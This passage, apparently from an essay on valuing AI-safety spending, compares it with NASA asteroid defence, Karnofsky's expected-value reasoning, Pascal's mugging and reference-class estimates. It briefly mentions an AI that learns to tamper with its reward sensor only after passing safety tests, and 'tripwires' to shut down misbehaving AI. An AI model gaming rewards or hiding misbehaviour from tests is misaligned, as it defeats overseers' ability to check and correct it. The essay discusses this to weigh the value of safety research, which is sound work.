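The estimate is very sensitive to its assumptions. Chevalier counts a city-killer that hits the United States as though it killed everyone in the country. If it killed a million people instead, nearly all of the expected deaths would come from larger asteroids, and the price would rise to about $1.2 million per life. That figure still assumes NASA has halved the risk from larger asteroids too. DART is weak evidence for this, because an asteroid a kilometre across has more than 300 times the mass of one 140 metres across. If the money has reduced only the risk from city-killers, it has saved about five expected American lives in ten years, at $600 million each, and the government overspent. But Chevalier thinks the reduction may be permanent, given some upkeep, and counting more than ten years of benefit would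 lower the price.

A low price per life could also mean that NASA found a bargain. Someone who buys bread for a dollar might have been willing to pay five. Chevalier addresses this by assuming constant returns, so that another $3 billion would have removed the other half of the risk. A government that declined to spend it would then be placing a low value on lives. But a demonstration like DART is mostly a one-off expense, and engineers would learn less from a second one. Chevalier acknowledges that worse returns would raise the implied value of a life, though she still thinks spending is probably low by the usual standard.

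Public opposition does not seem to be the obstacle to spending on asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 60% of American adults called asteroid monitoring a top priority for NASA and only 9% said the agency should not do it. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may care a great deal but find it hard to judge whether the government is spending enough on a very unlikely event. Chevalier thinks that judgement is even harder for AI, where the probability itself is a matter of opinion.

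### Applying the asteroid price to AI

Even at $0.75 million per life, a large cut in AI risk would be extremely valuable. Chevalier does not make this calculation, so the figures that follow are the author's own arithmetic. Halving a 1% ten-year risk would save 1.7 million expected American lives, worth about $1.3 trillion. The table varies the risk and the share of it that the spending removes:

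| Ten-year risk | Half removed | 1% removed | 0.01% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $6.4 trillion | $130 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 1% | $1.3 trillion | $26 billion | $260 million |
| 0.1% | $130 billion | $2.6 billion | $26 million |
| 0.01% | $13 billion | $260 million | $2.6 million |

Both assumptions change the value in proportion, but the share of risk removed adds more uncertainty to the result because there is so little evidence about it. Jones and Chevalier differ by a factor of ten on the price of a life, and surveys give at least some guide to the risk. But no one has measured how much of the risk a given sum would remove, and published assumptions vary widely.

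In Jones's model, spending $1.3 trillion would remove only about 1.5% of the risk, because halving even the removable part would take about $29 trillion, a year of American GDP. Shulman and Thornley assume that less than $400 billion, spent on AI, pandemics and nuclear war together, would cut the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The same money buys a cut about a twentieth as large in Jones's model. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, is more optimistic still. In that model, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%, or from 75% to 51% if the danger is greater. These figures come from a calibrated model and depend on its assumptions about how fast safety research reduces risk.

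At this price, halving the risk would therefore be worth at most $1.3 trillion, and a budget also has to reflect what halving it would cost. One per cent of American GDP for ten years is about $2.9 trillion. At Chevalier's price, removing a 1% risk entirely would be worth only $2.6 trillion, so spending Jones's 1% of GDP would not be justified even if it eliminated the risk. At $7.5 million per life, the same budget would pay for itself if it removed about 11% of the risk.

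### Counted asteroids and uncounted AI risks

Astronomers can count asteroids, measure their orbits and work out how often one of a given size should hit the Earth. They can also refine the estimate for a particular asteroid. In February 2025 the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth reached 3%, and further observations then ruled out an impact. The 1% in Jones's baseline is a credence, and no comparable measurement could bring it close to zero within weeks.

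A government would still have reason to consider the AI estimate. A 1% risk over ten years is about 400 times Chevalier's asteroid risk, so AI could still be the larger danger even if the estimate were far too high. But we can't infer from low spending on asteroids how a government would respond to a much larger risk that it cannot measure. Officials might spend less because the evidence is weaker, or more because the danger seems closer.

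Engineers also know that an asteroid defence has to find the object early and push it slightly, and DART has shown that a spacecraft can do the pushing. Chevalier thinks a national space agency may eventually be almost certain to deflect an asteroid that it detects years ahead, though she doesn't know what the chance is today. AI safety researchers have no equivalent demonstration for the most dangerous systems, because nobody has built them yet. A funder who demands the same chance of success per dollar would therefore spend less on AI, even at the same price per life.

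Countries can free-ride on both kinds of protection because the benefit goes to everyone, and each government has an incentive to count only the benefit to its own citizens. Chevalier estimates that the European Union spends at most $193 million a year on planetary defence, about half as much per person as the United States, although an asteroid big enough to destroy a city is about as likely to hit either. Other countries spend very little. Countries have cooperated on some projects. For example, NASA chose American scientists to take part in Hera, a European mission launched in 2024 to examine the asteroid that DART hit.

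Free-riding on AI safety could do more damage than free-riding on asteroid defence. Companies and governments can profit from developing AI quickly, whereas no country profits from making an asteroid strike more likely. If the United States paid for safety research, others could use the results without contributing, but they would at least be safer. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its own AI development instead, others might respond by taking greater risks. However, the people who create AI risk can also reduce it. Jones asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the revenue on safety research, an option that has no counterpart for asteroids.

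### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

Arguments for preventing extinction often depend on the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley try to do without them. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which is milder than an existential catastrophe because humanity might recover. With a world population below 9 billion, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in one. A 0.1-point cut in the risk therefore saves

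$$0.001 \times \tfrac{5}{9} \times 330 \text{ million} \approx 181{,}500 \text{ expected American lives}$$

At $7 million each, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, these lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays immediately and gets the benefit only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the value to $646 billion, still well above the cost of less than $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

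The arithmetic is deliberately cautious, but the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, which they call a low bar, and they think 0.5 points is a better estimate. The programme breaks even at about 0.06 points, so the cautious estimate leaves little room for error.

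It is also mainly a case for preparing for pandemics. Of the $320 billion in itemised costs, AI safety and governance account for up to $10 billion. At Chevalier's $0.75 million per life, the whole programme would fail the test even if it cut the risk by 0.5 points. The AI part would pass if it alone cut the risk by about 0.015 points.

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not justify some projects that would mainly benefit future generations. For example, a refuge where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild would save few of the people alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund refuges only as far as citizens want to pay for them on moral grounds. If each American would give $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley oppose spending more than citizens want to pay, because a policy that put overwhelming weight on future people could require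 extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept it.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do count the long-run future, and reach much larger figures. They imagine a planner who can develop an AI that takes over all economic decisions and raises growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, at some risk of immediate extinction. In their preferred case, the planner develops the AI only if that risk is below 0.28%. This threshold depends heavily on risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra wealth loses its value. With somewhat lower risk aversion, still within the range they consider, the planner would accept a 45% risk.

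They also estimate that the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10% risk of extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds, because in an economy growing at 30% a year, losing 87.5% of consumption only puts people about seven years behind where they would have been. The figure describes what a very rich future society might give up, and offers little guidance on how much a government should spend now.

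### Current spending on both risks

Most American money for planetary defence now goes to NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed to find the asteroids that Congress told NASA to look for in 2005. Congress gave it $300 million for the 2026 financial year, $34 million more than the White House had requested, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA requested about $38 million for the rest of planetary defence in its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025), so the total is probably around $340 million. NASA was still assembling the telescope in October 2026, six years after the original deadline for finding the asteroids (NASA, 2026).

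A congressional committee has proposed $283.7 million for the telescope in 2027, as AGU (2026) reported in May, but Congress had not settled NASA's budget by mid-November (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*).

Spending on AI safety is harder to add up because it comes from many sources. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. In 2026, Macroscopic Ventures plans to give about $100 million and SFF plans to give $20–40 million. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. Granted AI's *Congress Saves NASA Science Missions FY2026* reports $55 million for work on AI standards and safety at the US national standards institute. These sums leave out other funders and the safety teams inside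 AI companies, but they already come to well over half of NASA's planetary defence budget.

The private money may be less secure than NASA's. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that several major donors have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink safety budgets too. One reply to Chen is that the money might also matter less after a crash, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

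Suppose that all AI safety work costs $1 billion a year, or $10 billion over a decade. If the risk is 1%, then at Chevalier's price the work would pay for itself in American lives alone by cutting the risk by one part in 255, from 1% to about 0.996%. At Jones's price, one part in 2,550 would be enough. A government can therefore support this spending without accepting Jones's model or a high estimate of the risk, but it has to believe that the research reduces the risk by at least this much.

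## How charitable funders weighed AI risk as a long shot

Private donors can fund AI safety research without persuading voters, and some had to decide whether to do so long before anyone had surveyed thousands of experts about the danger. Holden Karnofsky's decision is unusually easy to follow because he published his reasoning at each stage. He co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator, in 2007, and for years declined to recommend the main organisation then working on AI risk. By 2016 he was making the subject a priority at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving.

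### The Singularity Institute and its critics

The organisation was the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. It aimed to develop "Friendly" AI, meaning AI whose goals fit reasonably well with what humans want.

In 2010 a critic on LessWrong, a forum popular with the institute's supporters, understood the institute's central claim to be that working on AI was the best way for an organisation like it to prevent an existential catastrophe. To support that claim, the institute needed a quantitative comparison with work on other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics. As far as the critic knew, it had never published one.

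Some supporters answered that hardly anyone was working on AI risk, so an extra dollar might do more good there even if other dangers were greater. The critic thought people might be neglecting a problem because they could do nothing about it. Another supporter replied that nobody could produce a detailed quantitative analysis of a technology that did not exist yet. That is fair, but it is also a reason not to be confident that AI should come first. The critic recommended learning more about all the risks before choosing one.

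Karnofsky's view was similar. GiveWell (2010) described the risks and benefits of AI as enormous but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. The following year he discussed the institute with Jaan Tallinn, one of its supporters, in an exchange published by GiveWell (2011). Tallinn hoped for research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an advanced AI if it misbehaved. He conceded that such tools were hard to value when nobody knew how soon they would be needed, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his problem with the idea.

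In his 2012 objections, Karnofsky imagined that the institute had built an AI it believed to be Friendly and that 100 of the best-qualified people in the world had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes.

Karnofsky also thought the institute was overlooking a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. A tool recommends a choice but doesn't carry it out, just as Google Maps compares routes and shows the user the best one but doesn't drive the car. He called a program that carries out its own choices an agent. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought it over 90% likely that the institute's distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

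The organisation also worried him. It had few impressive endorsements, and in 2009 someone had stolen $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Luke Muehlhauser, its director, read a draft and replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had not answered clearly in writing.

Karnofsky did not deny that AI could be dangerous, and he called reducing existential risk a fairly promising area for philanthropy. His doubts were about *s* − *s*₀, the difference money would make. He expected the institute's work to have no effect, and thought any effect would probably be harmful because the work encouraged people to build agents. Some supporters answered that, with stakes so high, even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. Karnofsky had already tried to refute that argument in 2011.

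### Pulling a wild estimate towards a prior

Karnofsky's refutation, in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), starts from restaurant reviews. A new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars, and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older restaurant's score more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusts for small numbers of reviews by treating every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under the same rule, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

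Karnofsky thinks donors should treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. They begin with a prior, which is what they would have believed about the charity before seeing the estimate, and move away from it only as far as the estimate's reliability justifies. If both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, the adjusted value is an average of the two, with the more precise one counting for more:

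$$\text{adjusted value} = \frac{\mu/\sigma_0^2 + x/\sigma^2}{1/\sigma_0^2 + 1/\sigma^2}$$

Here *μ* and *σ*₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior, *x* is the estimate and *σ* is the standard deviation of its error.

In GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky sets the prior mean to 0, for an average charity, and its standard deviation to 1. The formula then shrinks to *x*/(*σ*² + 1). Suppose someone claims that a charity is worth 1,000 on this scale, and the estimate is so rough that its error is also 1,000. The adjusted value is

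$$\frac{1000}{1000^2 + 1} \approx 0.001$$

so the charity is barely better than average.

| Estimate | Error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |

In the first three rows, a bigger claim leads to a lower adjusted value because Karnofsky assumes that the error grows in proportion to the estimate. This keeps the chance that the charity is no better than average at about 16%. The philosopher Toby Ord doubted in a comment that the error should grow so fast. If it grew with the square root of the estimate, the charity that claims 1,000 would have an adjusted value of almost exactly 1, about a thousand times higher than under Karnofsky's assumption.

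A donor can also reduce the error by collecting more evidence. If 100 independent estimates of a charity's value are all 10, each with an error of 10, their average has an error of 1 and the adjusted value rises from 0.1 to 5. Karnofsky therefore prefers to examine a charity from many angles instead of refining a single calculation. He warns that separate calculations are rarely independent, because they tend to share data and assumptions.

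A funder who compares many programmes has another reason to be cautious. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased, because a lucky error probably helped it come top. If ten programmes are all worth 0 and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5.

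The most damaging objections concern the shape of the prior. A normal distribution has very thin tails, so the chance of a charity being seven standard deviations above average is one in hundreds of billions. Carl Shulman, who later wrote the cost-benefit study with Thornley, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Someone with a normal prior could never accept this, however good the evidence, because a hoax or systematic mistake would always seem more likely.

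Shulman also argued that the normal prior, which is a belief about charities, absurdly implies that civilisation is doomed. Astronomers have found most of the largest dangerous asteroids for a few million dollars a year, which was extraordinarily good value if humanity has a long and populous future to protect. The prior rules out such good value, so humanity must not have that future.

Karnofsky replied that he had used normal distributions for simplicity. He thought a lognormal prior, which is normal on a logarithmic scale, was quite defensible and would lead to the same broad conclusions. Ord thought even a lognormal prior had too thin a tail to allow for successes like the eradication of smallpox.

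A lognormal prior makes more difference than Karnofsky's reply suggests. *On priors* gives rough standard deviations for the errors in several estimates: 0.3 orders of magnitude for a malaria charity and 2 for AI safety. Suppose the malaria charity looks 10 times as good as the median charity, AI safety looks 1,000 times as good, and the prior has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. These are the results:

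| | Raw estimate | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria charity | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| AI safety | 1,000 | 4 | 33 |

The adjustment removes nearly all of AI safety's apparent advantage. AI safety now has a lower median value than the malaria charity, but its mean, which determines expected value, is still about three times as high because it keeps a small chance of being enormously valuable. The same prior gives a charity that nobody has studied a mean of 14, higher than the malaria charity's. Karnofsky had complained that taking rough estimates literally does not penalise ignorance, and a lognormal prior can have the same fault.

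### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky had already named the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm a vast number of people if you refuse. You don't believe the threat, but you can't be certain it's false. If you put the chance that it's real at 1 in 10²⁴ and the stranger threatens 10³⁰ people, the expected number of victims if you refuse is a million. If you think the threat is less likely than that, the stranger can name a larger number of people.

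Under Karnofsky's formula, the offer from Pascal's mugger is worth almost nothing, because a claim of size *X* with an error of size *X* has an adjusted value of about 1/*X*. But the formula assumes the true value is spread smoothly around the claimed one, and the mugger's threat is either real or empty. Anyone who thinks the threat has even a minute chance of being real, and that this chance doesn't shrink as fast as *X* grows, still faces the original problem.

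Another response is to ignore every probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But anyone can divide a danger into smaller ones. A 1 in 500,000 risk that a collider destroys the Earth would be above the threshold, but if physicists described it as ten scenarios, each with a chance of 1 in 5 million, every scenario would fall below it. The rule is also dangerous if many people follow it. If a million people each take a separate 1 in 2 million risk of destroying the world, the chance that at least one of them does so is about 39%.

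Someone could instead limit how much any outcome can matter. Suppose the value of saving *N* people is *N*/(*N* + 10 billion), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The mugger then gains almost nothing by naming a larger number, but saving more real people also adds almost nothing once *N* is large. Saving a trillion people for certain would be slightly better than a 99% chance of saving a thousand trillion.

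The prior probability can also be set to fall as the claim grows, so that a stranger who claims power over *N* people starts with at most a 1 in *N* chance of telling the truth. This keeps the expected number of victims at one or fewer until some evidence arrives. But a person who really could save 10³⁰ people would then need evidence strong enough to overcome odds of 10³⁰ to 1 before believing it. Almost nothing would be strong enough, since the chance that the person has gone mad is far higher than 1 in 10³⁰. Shulman's objection to the normal prior applies here too.

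The last option is to accept the arithmetic and pay the mugger. Anyone who does this will also have to pay the next mugger, and will give up any ordinary good for a sufficiently extravagant promise. Philosophers have not agreed on which of these drawbacks is the least bad.

The case for AI safety may not need a solution to Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky noted that the most prominent people at the Singularity Institute, including Yudkowsky, also rejected the argument from a tiny chance. They thought donors should support the institute only if it was a strong organisation with strong arguments. The median estimate in the survey of AI researchers was a 5% risk, about the chance of rolling 11 with two dice, which is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging.

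However, a single grant would reduce the 5% risk only slightly. Suppose, for illustration, that spending $10 billion on research would cut the risk from 5% to 4.5%, and that every dollar contributes equally. A grant of $1 million would then lower the risk by 1 in 2 million. A funder who disregards probabilities below one in a million would reject that grant. But the same rule would exclude all 10,000 such grants, which together would remove a tenth of the risk.

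The grant is still a much better bet than paying the mugger. With about 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 4,100 expected lives at around $240 each. Its probability is small because a large effect has been divided into many parts, while the mugger's is small because no evidence supports his story. But if nobody can show that $10 billion would have the large effect, the grant starts to resemble the mugger's offer. Kent's argument for funding new physics has the same weakness.

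This was already the point of disagreement in 2011. In a comment on the GiveWell post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead saw no reason to be shocked if donors could have "some very small marginal effect on existential risk". Karnofsky replied that examining many giving opportunities had made him sceptical of any very large claim about the value of a donation.

### Open Philanthropy changes course

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky writes that in 2012 he assumed an important subject would have experts, and that if AI experts weren't endorsing the Singularity Institute, they probably had good arguments against it. He guessed that one of those arguments rested on the difference between tools and agents.

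After Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risk or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing it. In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose message struck Karnofsky as very similar to the institute's. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack the book, but it received a lot of favourable attention. The AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed that there was a real problem, and Karnofsky saw no researcher reply with the argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in early 2015 finally persuaded him that the strong counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

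Karnofsky had also learned more about reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding it for good results. He came to think that it might make agents easier to build than tools. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concludes that no established academic field had the relevant expertise.

This correction was sensible but limited. The experts' silence had been weak evidence against the danger, and it stopped being evidence once Karnofsky had a better explanation for it. That did not show that the danger was large or that research could reduce it.

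Open Philanthropy chose its causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance corresponds roughly to *P* × *V* in the value-per-dollar formula, and tractability to *s*. Neglectedness is a rough guide to *s*₀ and to how far the value of the next dollar has already fallen.

Karnofsky applied these criteria in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in 2016. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that someone would develop "transformative AI" within 20 years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He was more confident that the chance was at least 1%. He expected its effects to be good overall, but saw a danger that people would misuse it or lose control of it. His rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely, because people would take precautions, but that the stakes might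 still make the risk very important.

On neglectedness, he found only a few organisations working to reduce the risks, with little connection to mainstream AI research. Tractability had long been his greatest doubt, since research done decades too early could easily be useless. He now doubted it less because transformative AI seemed possible within 20 years and researchers could already describe problems to work on. For example, an AI trained to maximise a reward signal might learn to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, and might do so only after passing its safety tests.

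Karnofsky also looked for people who disagreed. Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers for conversations and got 25. It met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk. Karnofsky's reservations included the danger of an "echo chamber" and the possibilities that AI companies would do the work anyway and that alarming publicity would lead to bad regulation.

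The 2016 case contains no estimate of how much a given amount of money would reduce the risk. Karnofsky defended the decision as an example of "hits-based giving", which means backing many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few large successes will justify the total spending. Under this approach, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is worth the same as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. At a 2017 event, he imagined ten big bets of which nine fail, some comically, and one goes extremely well (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

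His main evidence was the history of philanthropy. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for early research on crop yields in poor countries, and many people credit the resulting Green Revolution with saving over a billion people from starvation. By one account, the philanthropist Katharine McCormick was the only funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

Hits-based giving seems to reverse Karnofsky's 2011 preference for strong evidence of a good result over weak evidence of a spectacular one, but the two positions are consistent if his prior had changed. Under a normal prior, successes like the Green Revolution are practically impossible, so there are no hits to look for. A funder who expects a few grants to do more good than all the rest must assume a distribution with a fat right tail, as Shulman and Ord had recommended. Karnofsky writes that the historical cases seemed frequent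 and large enough to learn from even after he allowed for survivorship bias, the tendency to hear only about the successes. But nobody has counted the failed long shots, so it is hard to know how fat the tail is.

The comparison with venture capital, which Karnofsky also draws, is weaker for AI safety than for most causes. Open Philanthropy counts more than 240 grants in its programme on AI risk, but their chances of success are linked. If advanced AI turns out to be easy to control, none of them was needed, and if it turns out to be impossible to control, they may all fail. Funders therefore can't rely on the 91% chance of at least one great success that 240 independent grants would have at 1% each. Unlike investors, funders of safeguards also often don't learn which of their bets succeeded.

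### Resilient foods and the length of the future

The 2010 critic had asked for a quantitative comparison between AI and other existential risks. Denkenberger and colleagues later compared AI safety with resilient foods, which people could still produce if a nuclear winter or another disaster ruined agriculture. They built two versions of a model, one with inputs drawn partly from a survey of researchers and the other with one team member's judgements. They put probability distributions on the inputs and ran each version many times. In both versions, resilient foods were probably the better use of the next dollar.

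The main assumption is that a famine could do lasting damage to humanity's future even if it left survivors. Suppose the chance of such a famine this century is 10% and it would destroy a tenth of the future's value. The expected loss is 1% of that value, compared with 5% for a 5% risk of extinction from AI. At equal cost, work on food is then the better investment only if the share of famine risk it removes is more than five times the share of extinction risk that work on AI removes. If the famine would destroy only a thousandth of the future's value, the share must be more than 500 times as large.

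Research on food does have the advantage that people can test it now. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) considers how quickly industrial food production could replace farming, and concludes that in the worst case the switch might be possible before existing supplies ran out, but "is by no means guaranteed". The remaining problems are practical, such as making the foods more nutritious and finding the minimum equipment needed for small-scale production.

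Whether survivors would rebuild also matters to AI safety. Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* begins with two wars imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. One kills 99% of people, after which civilisation probably recovers, and the other kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be far worse, because it would also prevent all future generations from existing.

Thorstad's challenge to arguments that rely on those generations is that a high level of risk makes the future shorter, and so reduces the value of protecting it. A simple model shows why. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and every century carries the same risk *r* of extinction. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v*/*r*. Now suppose a programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its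 value is

$$f r \times \frac{v}{r} = f v$$

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%. A higher risk gives the programme more to prevent but leaves less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel out. The benefit is still large, but it is nowhere near astronomical.

The usual response is to assume that the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and one in a million in every later one, humanity can expect about a million more centuries if it survives this one, and halving this century's risk adds about 100,000 centuries on average. Some supporters of AI safety expect such a fall in risk because they think a well-designed AI would protect humanity from other dangers. But the value of the research then depends on this prediction as well as on the risk from AI this century.

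### Mathematicians and a tenth of a per cent

In the summer of 2026 Jacob Tsimerman received a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and immediately said he would give up mathematical research to work on AI safety. In September he announced the Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed to join its scientific advisory panel, although he was less worried than Tsimerman and did not consider himself an expert.

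Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, gives a short calculation in support of the new institute. If mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they save more than eight million expected lives:

$$0.001 \times 8.2 \text{ billion} = 8.2 \text{ million}$$

The calculation counts only people alive now, so Thorstad's challenge does not affect it. Even at the low price per life that Chevalier inferred from asteroid defence, those lives would be worth about $6 trillion.

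The calculation requires a cut of 0.1 percentage points, for example from 5% to 4.9%. If mathematicians instead reduced a 5% risk by a thousandth of its value, they would save about 410,000 expected lives. More importantly, the calculation includes no reason to think that they can achieve either reduction. Multiplying the 0.1% by the world's population doesn't make it more likely to be true, because it is still an assumption about *s* − *s*₀, the quantity that Karnofsky doubted in 2012.

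The case would still be good even if the estimates were badly wrong. If there is only a one in a thousand chance that the mathematicians achieve the full 0.1-point cut, and no chance that they do harm, the expected saving is 8,200 lives. But Gowers's calculation also leaves out what else those people could do with their time. According to Gowers, Tsimerman himself expects that an international treaty slowing AI development would do far more for safety than better mathematical foundations, especially in the short term. A mathematician who could help bring about such a treaty might therefore save more lives that way. Tsimerman gives up less than most researchers would by leaving mathematics, because he no longer saw much future for the kind of research he enjoyed.

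## Estimating from one example or none: the origin of life and AI catastrophe

The AI researchers' median estimate of 5% summarizes their opinions. An insurer instead estimates a probability by counting past cases. Those cases form the reference class, and the estimate depends on which class the insurer chooses.

Any single event belongs to many classes, and different classes give it different probabilities. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's 1949 description of this problem. For example, accident rates differ for young drivers, city drivers and sports-car owners, and a 25-year-old who lives in a city and owns a sports car belongs to all three groups. A car insurer can tolerate this because the rates are not very far apart. But the origin of life has only one known case, and AI catastrophe has none.

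### How the choice of class changes the estimate

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for estimating from a few cases. If something has happened *s* times in *n* cases, the probability that it will happen in the next one is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

The rule starts by assuming that every underlying rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the data, one where the event happened and one where it didn't, so the estimate is never exactly zero.

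The counts in this table are invented, but people have proposed similar classes for AI catastrophe:

| Reference class | Cases | Disasters or displacements | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technologies that people feared | 20 | 0 | 4.5% |
| The same, with a longer list | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Meetings between a more and a less capable species | 5 | 4 | 71% |

The highest estimate is 144 times the lowest. The first two rows could describe the same history, since counting nuclear power as one feared technology gives a shorter list than counting every type of reactor. The third row has the fewest cases and the highest estimate, and it counts displacement, which can be much milder than extinction.

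A forecaster can combine several classes instead of choosing one, but must then choose how to weight them. In *AI Reference Classes*, Freitas Groff (2023) combines classes to estimate the effects of superhuman AI over fifty years. One class is the arrival of a newly capable species, with evidence such as the share of large animals that died out soon after humans reached them. Freitas Groff takes a weighted geometric mean and sets some of the weights by intuition. For the invented table, equal weights would give 5.4%, and doubling the weight on the species row would raise this to about 10%.

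Laplace's rule also assumes a probability of 50% before any cases have been observed, which is far too high for most things. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how this affects a forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. AI research began in 1956, and 64 years had passed without AGI by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten.

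When Davidson starts from 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 2, the chance of AGI by 2036 drops from 20% to 4%. His central estimate, after allowing for growth in the number of researchers and in computing power, is 8%, and he finds anything from 1% to 18% plausible. The invented table also depends on the starting point. If it were 1 in 300, the same 20 feared technologies would give 0.3% instead of 4.5%.

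Philosophers disagree about whether this is a real problem. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* argues that it isn't, because people construct probabilities rather than discover a single true one for each event. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, had already objected that theories of probability which escape the problem leave it unclear why anyone should let probabilities guide a decision. This objection matters in practice to a funder, who still has to decide which estimate to act on if 0.5% and 71% are both legitimate constructions.

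Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual's probability from making many such predictions at once. An insurer with many customers can check whether about 5% of those it gave a 5% chance of an accident went on to have one, but nobody can run that check on human extinction.

### Life's early start on Earth

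The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom noticed in the case for collider safety also makes it hard to learn from Earth how common life is elsewhere, because nobody could have found themselves on a planet without life. Earth is one success in one case, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 2/3 that life will arise on the next planet like it. But even if life arose on only one planet in a billion, that planet's inhabitants would also count one success in one case.

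The astronomer Daniel Whitmire disputes this. According to *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026), he argues that we should judge the evidence from the standpoint of a time before life began, when Earth was indistinguishable from other lifeless planets of its kind and could therefore represent all of them. But we picked Earth after life began, because we live here. Even if only one planet in a billion had life, its inhabitants could use Whitmire's argument to conclude that life is common.

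Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) calculate in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that if life could arise in *N* places, the existence of observers suggests that the chance of observers arising in each place is not far below 1/*N*. With a million places, a chance of 1 in 100,000 in each place fits the evidence as well as a chance close to 1.

The timing of life's origin might be more informative. Life appeared within a few hundred million years of the Earth becoming habitable, which seems surprising if its origin was a rare accident. Spiegel and Turner tested this inference in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011). After life began, evolution took nearly 4 billion years to produce intelligent observers. If it usually takes that long, observers will find themselves only on planets where life began early, however rare life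 is.

In their model, life arises at random at a rate of *λ* times per billion years. Let *a* be the time by which life had appeared on Earth, and *b* the longest it could have taken and still left time for observers to evolve. Given that observers exist, the probability of a start as early as Earth's is

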